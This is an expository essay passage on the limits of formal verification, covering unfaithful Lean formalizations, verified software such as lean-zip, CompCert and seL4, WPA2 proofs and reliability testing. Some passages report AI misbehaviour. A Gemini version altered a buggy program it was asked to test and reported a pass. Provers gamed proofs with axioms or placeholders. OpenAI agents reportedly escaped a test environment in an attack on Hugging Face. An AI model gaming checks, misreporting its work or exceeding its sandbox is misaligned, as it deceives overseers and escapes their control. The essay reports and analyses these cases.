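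Lean's list of axioms doesn't show such a shortcut, because the definition changes what the theorem means without adding an axiom. The list does show a cruder shortcut, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used this placeholder. A trivial definition can also be an honest mistake. In a formalization from kinetic theory, which describes the motion of large numbers of particles, a human reviewer found a statement about a class of functions that contained only the zero function.

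A model sometimes replaces its task with an easier one. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* gives an example from ordinary software testing. An early version of Google's Gemini, asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. The post warns that a model asked to verify complicated code may likewise prove something about a simpler rewrite, although the bugs are likely to be in the complicated parts.

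### How often it happens

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks, collections of formal problems for testing AI provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems in total. One checker, for example, looks for divisions and issues a warning if it can't prove that the denominator is never 0. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a certificate that something was definitely wrong, such as numbers that made the statement false.

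Neither figure is an error rate, because some of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of others, so the same fault can count several times, and many warnings are false alarms. Of the 398 certified findings, 208 come from a benchmark called ProverBench, where the checkers flagged 199 uses of axioms. Many of these findings are therefore probably not mistranslations, but they are still serious, because a prover can "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that states the answer. The full version of FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, or at most about 2.5 percent. That percentage excludes faults that have no automatic certificate, such as a true and provable statement about the wrong thing.

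These faults distort the scores of AI provers in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. Repairing statements that had been too weak, and so too easy to prove, lowered the provers' scores.

The best recent measurement of unfaithful translation comes from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They had several AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation "compiles" if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. To count as faithful, it also had to score at least 9 out of 10 from two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations randomly sampled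 from a separate system.

The researchers' own agent, which combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. Human reviewers examined all 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27 percent of the agent's compiling translations differed in meaning from the textbook.

Newer models do much better. The judge GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21 percent of those it wrote itself without tools. The two newer models produced 54 translations that compiled but failed the test, and a further review classified only 4 of these as wrong. That review used AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work. The test can also accept bad translations. Human reviewers disagreed with about 4 percent of its acceptances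 for older systems. An error rate of a few percent would fit these results. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, includes definitions, which earlier tests of faithfulness did not cover.

Feedback from Lean can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the rise in the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain failed the test for meaning. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step, shows how this can happen. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps but on 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In many of these cases, Lean would not accept the statement until the system fixed a mistake, so the system fixed it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The error rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps, which are the ones a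 check most needs to represent accurately.

### Reading the statements

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the formal statement and every definition that affects its meaning. The proof can be left to the kernel, so there may be little to read. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, present a program that works out what remains. It starts from a theorem and keeps the definitions that appear in its statement, then the definitions those depend on, and so on. It ignores everything that only the proofs use but always keeps the project's axioms. The saving varies widely:

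| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to read |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A construction of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result on the security of digital signatures | 9 | 8 |

In three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the program removed 94 to 99 percent of the items on average. In the project on digital signatures, which consists mostly of definitions, it removed 27.3 percent. Yanahama and Sannai caution that they counted items and did not measure reading time. They also assume that the definitions in Mathlib are right, which is reasonable for the common ones because many people use them and an error would soon interfere with proofs of expected theorems.

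When a project writes its own definitions, a reader has to compare each defined term with its usual meaning. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines a laboratory's release of Lean proofs in which the statements made up only 0.263 percent of the text. But the 38 theorem statements came with 218 local definitions. One file included its own definitions of Turing machines and NP, a standard class of computational problems. According to the laboratory's records, no human expert in the field had compared these definitions with the usual ones.

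*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that kept its final statements in separate files and reviewed them independently of the proofs. The reviewers compared each definition with the mathematical literature and with the way later parts of the project would use it. If a shared statement needed correction, the coordinator reopened every affected review. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that goes through a paper result by result and marks each one as missing from the Lean code, planned, stated without proof, partly matched or fully formalized. This helps catch results that nobody has translated, which someone reading only the Lean code could easily overlook.

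Readers can still miss an error when the wrong statement looks right. Mejari and colleagues recommend comparing the Lean statement with the intended one symbol by symbol, but in Tao's case the symbols n^(3/2) matched. An automatic checker for natural-number division would probably have flagged the exponent. AI models can screen statements for less obvious errors, but they raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct.

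### Checks by translation and proof

Another remedy is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into prose without seeing the original, so that the author can compare the translation with the original. This helps people who can't read Lean, and it can reveal a dropped hypothesis or a changed quantifier. It might well have missed Tao's error, since the natural translation of n^(3/2) is "n to the power 3/2". The model can also make new mistakes. In the *LeanSide* study, translation back into prose contributed to 4 of the 40 unfaithful cases.

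Proving expected consequences is more like testing a program. If someone had substituted 10,000 for n and tried to prove that the term equals 1,000,000, the attempt would have failed and exposed the error. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) automate this in *The Faithfulness Gap*. A model reads the original prose and proposes statements that should follow from it and others that shouldn't. Lean then tries to derive them from the formal version. Both kinds are necessary because a formal version that is too weak will lack some expected consequences, but one that is too strong will have all of them, so only an unwanted consequence can expose it.

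On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6 percent of the unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3 percent for an AI judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the faithful ones. These are good results, but false alarms would still outnumber real errors if the translator rarely made mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 translations were unfaithful, the method would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 29 faithful ones. A model also writes the test statements and translates them into Lean, so it may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find.

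Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as matching an acceptable one if each provably implies the other. This definition also has a logical problem, because a statement that already has a proof follows from any premise, so any two theorems imply each other. By this definition, "2 + 2 = 4" would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. In practice, the method allows Lean only 30 seconds and a few simple techniques for each test, so most successful derivations presumably use the statement under test.

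The same difficulty affects comparisons between independent translations, in which Lean tries to prove each version from the other. Zhang and colleagues address this by checking that each proof uses the statement it starts from. They compared 183 pairs of translations that had passed their test and proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ.

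A comparison of this kind can reveal a condition that one translator dropped, but not a mistake that both translators made. If two people both wrote n^(3/2) with natural numbers, they would get a proof that their versions agree. The translations that Zhang and colleagues compared all came from variants of one agent, so they were not very independent. When AI models judged translations, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 that GPT-5.2 accepted, but Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors.

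As a simpler precaution, one commenter on *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are the commenter's own and "hopefully random". As in proof-carrying code, whoever supplies the proof doesn't choose the theorem.

### Why faithfulness has no formal proof

A formal proof can only relate formal statements to one another. To prove that a Lean statement F matches an intention, someone would first have to write the intention as another formal statement, I. They might then prove in Lean that F and I are equivalent, but people would still have to judge whether I matches the intention. Proving that would require yet another formal statement, and so on without end. Yanahama and Sannai's guarantee is therefore conditional. If the library and the items left to read are all correct in meaning, then the theorem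 is too, but only a reader can establish that they are.

The intention may also be less definite than any formal statement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91 percent of cases. In one case, the Lean statement was that a certain map between groups never sends two different elements to the same place. It left out that the map preserves multiplication, because the map's type in Lean already guarantees this. Two of the three reviewers rejected the translation and the third accepted it. They understood the Lean statement but disagreed about whether a property guaranteed by the type counts as stated.

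Sometimes the informal statement itself is wrong. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. A translator could claim to be faithful either by following the text, which produces a false statement, or by correcting it, which produces what the author presumably meant.

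Proofs can still reduce the number of definitions a reader has to check. The benchmark ProofNet originally included its own definition of a "perfect set" because Mathlib had none. A later version uses the definition Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. Once that is done, a reader who trusts Mathlib's definition doesn't have to study the other one. The pharmacy has no such library for "may dispense", so a pharmacist has to read the formal definition and decide whether it is right.

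## From the verified model to the running system

Even with true premises, complete rules and a faithful specification, the pharmacy could hand out the wrong drug if its equipment did something the proof didn't cover. A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model, which consists of possible states and the steps between them. The result holds for the deployed system only if the model includes everything relevant that the system can do.

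Suppose the pharmacy keeps its drugs in a locked cabinet, and a program controls the motor that releases them. The cabinet must never release more packages than the kernel has approved. (A realistic specification would also track which drug goes to which patient.) The model has two numbers, A for approvals and R for releases, which are both 0 in the morning. It has two kinds of step:

- Approval: the kernel accepts a proof, and A goes up by 1.
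- Release: if R < A, the cabinet releases a package, and R goes up by 1.

A violation is any state in which R > A.

### How a finite proof covers every run

Engineers could test the program by simulating a million days of sales. Each passed test shows that one particular sequence of steps causes no violation, but the specification is about all sequences, however long. Kang and Kim write such a requirement like this:

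Safe(P) := ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The claim is that running the program P on any input x for any number of steps s produces no violation. A single violation refutes it, but passed tests prove it only if they are known to cover every case. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its states. But n bits of memory have up to 2ⁿ states, so 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

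The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that no step destroys, and that excludes a violation. For the cabinet, R ≤ A is an invariant:

1. At the start, R and A are both 0, so R ≤ A.
2. If R ≤ A before an approval, then R ≤ A + 1, so the property still holds afterwards.
3. A release happens only if R < A. These are whole numbers, so R + 1 ≤ A, and the property holds after the release too.
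4. If R ≤ A, then R > A is false, so there is no violation.

By induction, the property holds after any number of steps in any order. The proof covers two kinds of step and doesn't require tracing a whole run.

Finding the right invariant is often the hard part. Suppose the program releases packages in two stages. It first checks that R < A and switches on a signal, and then the motor releases a package and switches the signal off. R ≤ A is still true at all times, but it no longer works as an invariant, because it also holds in a state where R = A and the signal is on, and the next release from that state would break it. The program never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. The stronger invariant "R ≤ A, and if the signal is on, then R < A" rules that state out.

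Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Kang and Kim use this to show that, under mild conditions, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, even if a very good AI model suggests what to try. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, but the search for a proof may fail, and some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. Kang and Kim therefore recommend that engineers design a system containing an AI agent so that it is proved safe before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof later.

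### Four conditions for a safe deployment

A proof of Safe(P) shows that the deployed system is safe only if Kang and Kim's four conditions all hold: a sound verifier, a consistent theory, adequate definitions and an adequate schema. The first two matter for the cabinet's proof as they do for any other. The definitions are too weak to protect patients from mix-ups, because a violation is defined as R > A, and the cabinet could give each of two patients the other's drug without R exceeding A.

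The schema specifies what each symbol in the model stands for in the world, including which events count as inputs and which as violations.

In the cabinet's schema, R stands for the number of packages that have left the cabinet. But the program can't detect packages, so it adds 1 to R whenever it sends a command to the motor. If two packages stick together and drop out on one command, six may have left when R is 5.

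The proof can't reveal this, because it uses R only as a number and would be just as valid if R counted commands or packages. Kang and Kim treat the schema as a definition that connects the proved statement to the world. No derivation inside a formal system can show that one of its definitions is wrong, so somebody has to compare the model with the cabinet.

Kang and Kim give the example of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which a package registry in the test environment could do more than the test designers had assumed. A valid proof about the assumed registry would not have prevented the agents' escape. Kang and Kim add that an adversary tests the schema on the deployed system, so nobody can take it for granted as mathematicians do their shared background.

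They also write that proofs can share everything except the schema. That is true of the verifier, the theory and general library definitions, but the definition of a violation is usually specific to one system, as it is for the cabinet. So whoever deploys a new system normally has to examine both its specification and its schema.

### The lean-zip case

Lean-zip is an implementation of zlib, a widely used data compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

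This guarantee is strong but limited. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor something else. The library has further proofs about its compression method and its checksums.

In April 2026 a programmer tested the library and described the results in a blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer used an AI agent, Claude, to do the testing, and first removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. They ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48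 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, and used several tools that detect memory faults, such as reading past the end of a buffer.

None of this turned up a memory fault in the verified code, but Claude found two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests memory for an array, the runtime adds some space for its own records. If the request was close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little memory, and the incoming data overflowed it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. In Lean's logic, an array is a mathematical object that can't overflow, so the model didn't include this kind of failure.

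The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It requested as much memory as the archive specified, without checking that amount against the size of the actual file. A tiny archive that falsely listed a file as enormous could therefore crash the program. The standard unzip program makes this check. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so no theorem was wrong. But it is easy to lose track of which code the proofs cover. The post at first describes the code under test as "purely the verified code", although that code included the archive reader.

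The programmer considers the absence of memory faults the more remarkable result, since zip software written in C has had such faults for decades. That seems right, but the absence is probably due mostly to the programming language, Lean, which prevents most memory faults whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The unverified archive reader had no memory faults either.

The theorem about compression excludes even a bug that would corrupt one file in a trillion, for all data under a gigabyte, provided that the compiled program behaves as Lean's logic describes. Such a bug would very likely have gone undetected in the 105 million runs, especially as the fuzzers checked mainly for crashes.

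But an attacker can choose which part of a program to attack. Someone who used lean-zip to open archives from strangers would have been exposed to both bugs, whatever the theorem guaranteed about compression.

### Earlier tests of verified software

Lean-zip's bugs resemble what researchers had found years earlier in a compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used.

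One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith still found six bugs of one kind that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One involved this expression:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert produced code that evaluated it as false, which happens if the computer treats −1 as unsigned, since it then becomes the largest number available. All six bugs were in the front end, which nobody had verified. The main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

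Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected such an instruction, as the developers had assumed it would.

By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time looking. All the others had bugs in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith was designed to find such bugs, so its failure to find any in CompCert is good evidence for the value of the proof. This evidence covers only the kinds of programs Csmith could generate, which at that time contained no floating-point numbers, recursion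 or dynamic memory allocation.

Distributed systems are a harder test, because they depend on networks and disks that often misbehave. They keep copies of data on several servers, which have to stay consistent when messages get lost or a server crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In each, a "shim layer" of unverified code connects the verified part to the operating system. The researchers found 16 bugs:

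| System | Verified protocol | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found none, which is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement and well-established unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

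Most of the shim-layer bugs came from a false assumption about the system's environment. Verdi's server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data.

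One crash happened in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another had to compile a list of what the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for every entry and ran out of memory. It would have worked on a machine with unlimited memory, but the proof had left out memory limits, so Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug.

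Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs of Verdi and Chapar were not meant to rule this out, because they covered only safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. A server that does nothing satisfies many such properties, just as a cabinet that never opens satisfies R ≤ A. A guarantee that a system will eventually respond requires a separate theorem.

IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The existing program did this anyway, so the bug in the specification did no harm. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement, and they added a comment to the code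 to make this clear. Anyone who relied on the word "verified" without reading the specification could easily have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

The bugs were concentrated where verified code meets unverified code, in parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They based the tests on bugs they had already found, so this figure doesn't measure how well the tests would work on another system. But testing a few hundred lines thoroughly is feasible, and IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

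### Two proofs with a gap between them

A system can be insecure even if each of its parts has a correct proof. This happened with WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi connections. When a phone joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to establish a shared secret key. They then encrypt their data with this key and a nonce, a number that must be different for every message. The phone generates its nonces by counting upwards.

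*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how the proofs fit together. Researchers had shown in 2005 that the handshake produces a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as nobody uses a nonce twice with the same key. To conclude that a phone's traffic is secure, one needs another premise:

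The phone never uses the same nonce twice with the same key.

Nobody had proved this premise, and it was false. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a phone reinstall a key it was already using. Installing a key resets the counter, so the phone would reuse nonces, and the attacker could decrypt some of its traffic. Their paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that this doesn't contradict the 2005 proof. The key stays secret, as the theorem requires, but the proof didn't model when a device installs it.

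Devices that implemented the standard faithfully were vulnerable to the attack on the main handshake. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped it because they ignored a repeated message that the standard required them to accept, although a related attack still worked against both.

In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens published new variants of the attack that got around both the countermeasure they had proposed and the one the standards body had adopted. They had supported their own countermeasure with informal arguments.

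*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to include the attacks. It covers key installation, repeated messages and a sleep mode that might seem irrelevant to security. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce, whereas formal models often assume that encryption is perfect. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the known attacks. After adding some that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, Cremers and colleagues could prove that the keys stay secret and that the handshake does what it should.

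The reproduced attacks are a good reason to trust this model more than its predecessor from 2005. But it models only the protocol's design, which the standard describes in more than 3,000 pages. A programmer who makes a mistake implementing that design can still produce an insecure phone.

### A published list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system. It keeps programs separate, so that an attacker who takes over one can't interfere with the others. Its developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. *seL4*, an article on this work in Communications of the ACM, states in its abstract that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The microkernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

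The project's website now has a page on the subject, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Together with an older list by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the original proof, it shows what has changed:

| Assumed to be correct | Current status |
|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | No longer assumed on supported processors, with the right settings |
| Assembly code | Still assumed, reviewed by hand |
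| Boot code | Still assumed, reviewed by hand |
| Handling of caches and address translation | Still assumed, reviewed by hand |
| Hardware | Still assumed to meet its specification, with no tampering and within its operating conditions |
| Devices that access memory directly | Still on the list |

The developers no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct, even though they didn't verify it. A tool translates both the C code and the finished machine code into the same simple language, then tries to prove that they match. Bugs in GCC therefore matter only if they affect this particular build. The project didn't use CompCert instead because the code it generates runs more slowly than GCC's, and its proofs use a different logic and a different formal description of C (Colias Group slides, 2025).

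According to the project, people could in theory verify the low-level code too, since at least two research groups have verified assembly code and hardware management elsewhere. Verification can reduce the assumption about hardware but cannot remove it. A proof could show that a chip's design meets its specification, but someone would still have to check that the chip in the machine matches the design and has not overheated.

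The project has also proved more about seL4 without removing the remaining assumptions. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces a proof for 64-bit Arm processors that a program running on seL4 can't learn information without authorization. The announcement links this result to the list of assumptions, so readers can see what it depends on. The list also shows the developers where to concentrate their manual checks.

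A list like this helps only people who know which version they have. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 doesn't necessarily give you a verified microkernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. Even with a verified configuration, the designers of the surrounding system have to set up the kernel correctly. If the maker of the pharmacy's cabinet advertised that it ran on seL4, the pharmacist still wouldn't know whether the motor releases one package at a time.

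The pharmacy could write a list of its own for the proof that R ≤ A:

- Each command to the motor releases at most one package.
- Packages leave the cabinet only through the motor, so nobody opens it with a key.
- A and R keep their values if the power fails.

The model has no step in which the power fails, so power failures are easy to overlook. Suppose the cabinet has released 40 packages with 40 approvals when the power fails. If the program saved A to disk but kept R only in memory, it restarts with A = 40 and R = 0. It could then release another 40 packages without any new approvals, and R ≤ A would hold the whole time.

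## Testing a domain model against the world

The pharmacy's listed assumptions, its rules and its interaction list are all claims about the world. A kernel can't check such claims, but people can gather evidence about them. Before the system goes into use, they can study what the rules imply and test the rules on real cases. Afterwards, they can watch for events that the model rules out.

### Conclusions and imaginary patients

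Someone reading the interaction list has to think of ibuprofen to notice that it is missing. The gap is easier to spot if a program writes out what the rules imply. A pharmacist could ask the program which painkillers the rules allow for a patient on warfarin. The answer would include ibuprofen, and most pharmacists would object at once.

This is like testing a single formal statement by its consequences, except that an expert on medicines judges them. The expert has to ask the right question, because nobody will read the model's conclusions about every possible pair of drugs. An expert who shares the author's mistake will accept the wrong conclusion too.

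A solver can pick the cases instead, by searching for an imaginary patient and sale that the rules allow. If the model records how many tablets a patient buys but no rule limits the number, the solver may return a patient who buys 5,000 tablets of ibuprofen in one visit. The pharmacist then sees that a rule is missing, even without having thought about quantities beforehand. The solver may also return a pregnant four-year-old, because nothing in the model connects age with pregnancy. But it can't return a patient with a stomach ulcer if the model has no term for one.

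### Damaging the rules on purpose

Many developers also keep a set of test cases with the right answers. In mutation testing, a program damages the rules in small ways and reruns the tests to find out how much they check. Say the pharmacy has 500 test sales, and the program deletes the condition about allergies. If all 500 sales still get the right verdict, the tests include no patient for whom an allergy is the only reason to refuse, and the pharmacy should add one.

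The program can also delete entries from the interaction list, one at a time. If the tests fail for 240 of 300 deletions, they might also detect about 80 percent of the entries the author forgot. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to forget obscure interactions, which are also less likely to appear in the tests. The program can't damage a rule nobody wrote, so it will never reveal that a rule about ulcers is missing.

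### Counting real cases

More direct evidence comes from real cases that the people writing the rules had not seen. The pharmacy could have pharmacists decide what should have happened in a random sample of past sales, then compare their decisions with the program's. If the decisions all match, the number of cases sets an upper limit on how often the program is likely to be wrong.

Let p be the probability that the program gives the wrong verdict on a random sale. If the cases are independent, the probability of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

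(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 sales without a mistake supports a failure rate of at most 1 percent, and a run of 30,000 supports at most 0.01 percent. If the true rate were above 1 percent, 300 correct verdicts in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. One mistake among n cases raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the authors then correct the rules, they need new cases to test them, because the old ones have influenced the rules.

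Harm is still possible even with a good result. A pharmacy with 300 sales a day and a failure rate of 0.01 percent would still make a mistake about once a month. Gathering the evidence is also slow. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each case, 30,000 cases take more than a year of full-time work.

The bound holds only if the cases are a fair sample of future sales. Suppose one sale in 200 involves warfarin. A random sample of 300 sales then has a 22 percent chance of containing none, and the program could be wrong about every patient on warfarin without exceeding the 1 percent bound. The pharmacy can test this group separately, but it needs 300 sales to patients on warfarin to get the same bound for them. Fifty sales to one patient don't count as fifty independent cases.

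Conditions also change. Last year's sales are no evidence about a drug that came on the market this spring.

The labels can be wrong as well. If the person who left ibuprofen off the list also labels the test sales, she will probably mark the sale to the patient on warfarin as correct, and the test will pass. Outcomes aren't reliable labels either. Many patients who take both drugs together will not bleed, so an uneventful month doesn't show that the sale was safe.

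### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems such as flight control, which might be required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. Such a system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for more than 1.1 million years to expect one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would take 114 years.

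Testers who repair each bug they find may still need an impractical amount of time to reach the required failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair but only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

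These figures assume ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A pharmacy's program is closer to this slow case, since a computer could run through years of sales quickly. But someone has to check whether each answer is right. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per sale by the 3/n rule, the pharmacy would need three billion reliably labeled cases.

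Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more positive. He argues that people can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. His view is compatible with that of Butler and Finelli, who object only to claims of extremely low failure rates. The pharmacy can realistically test whether a premise holds in 99 or 99.9 percent of cases and use the remaining doubt in Adams's sum, but testing can't show that the premise never fails.

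### Rule sets written independently

A second interaction list, written by someone else, can reveal mistakes in the first without anyone labeling cases. Like the consistency check on two combined lists, this method misses mistakes that both lists share, so it is less useful the more often separate authors make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which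 they had tested thoroughly.

Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them too.

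About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, the program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer considered only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to a flaw in the requirements.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines long, and all of them solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. On each input, at least 19 of the 27 versions were right, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure. But hardly anyone can afford 27 versions, and comparing two could easily miss a fault they share.

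Testers also cannot establish that versions fail independently if failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, testers would probably still see no joint failure in 100 years of running the versions.

Cost used to be the main objection to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Models could write several interaction lists just as cheaply, but different models tend to make the same errors, as Zhang and colleagues found with translations into Lean. Human authors who rely on the same reference work will also copy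 its omissions. A pharmacy that wants independent lists should give each author different sources.

### Arm's processor specification

One large project used several of these methods together. Arm designs the processors in most mobile phones, and its specification defines what each instruction must do. A proof about machine code for an Arm chip takes such a description as a premise, as the work by Appel's group did for the Sparc. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes how the five-year project converted more than 6,000 pages of Arm's documentation into a specification that a computer can execute.

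The team could then treat the specification as if it were a processor and run the programs Arm uses to test its chips. Over 11,000 of these programs were for 64-bit processors, with more than 2.5 billion instructions, and over 3,500 were for microcontrollers, with more than 250 million. The specification passed every test of individual instructions. For the 64-bit processors, it passed 99 percent of the tests of memory and 98 percent of the tests of switching between 32-bit and 64-bit modes. These results exclude tests of debugging and multiprocessor features, which make up just under half of all the tests.

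One failed test revealed a contradiction between the English text and the formal part of the specification. The test had originally agreed with the formal part, but Arm's simulator followed the English text, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. When the team asked the architects, they confirmed that the formal part was right. Arm then had to correct the text, the test and the simulator.

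Other methods found other kinds of errors:

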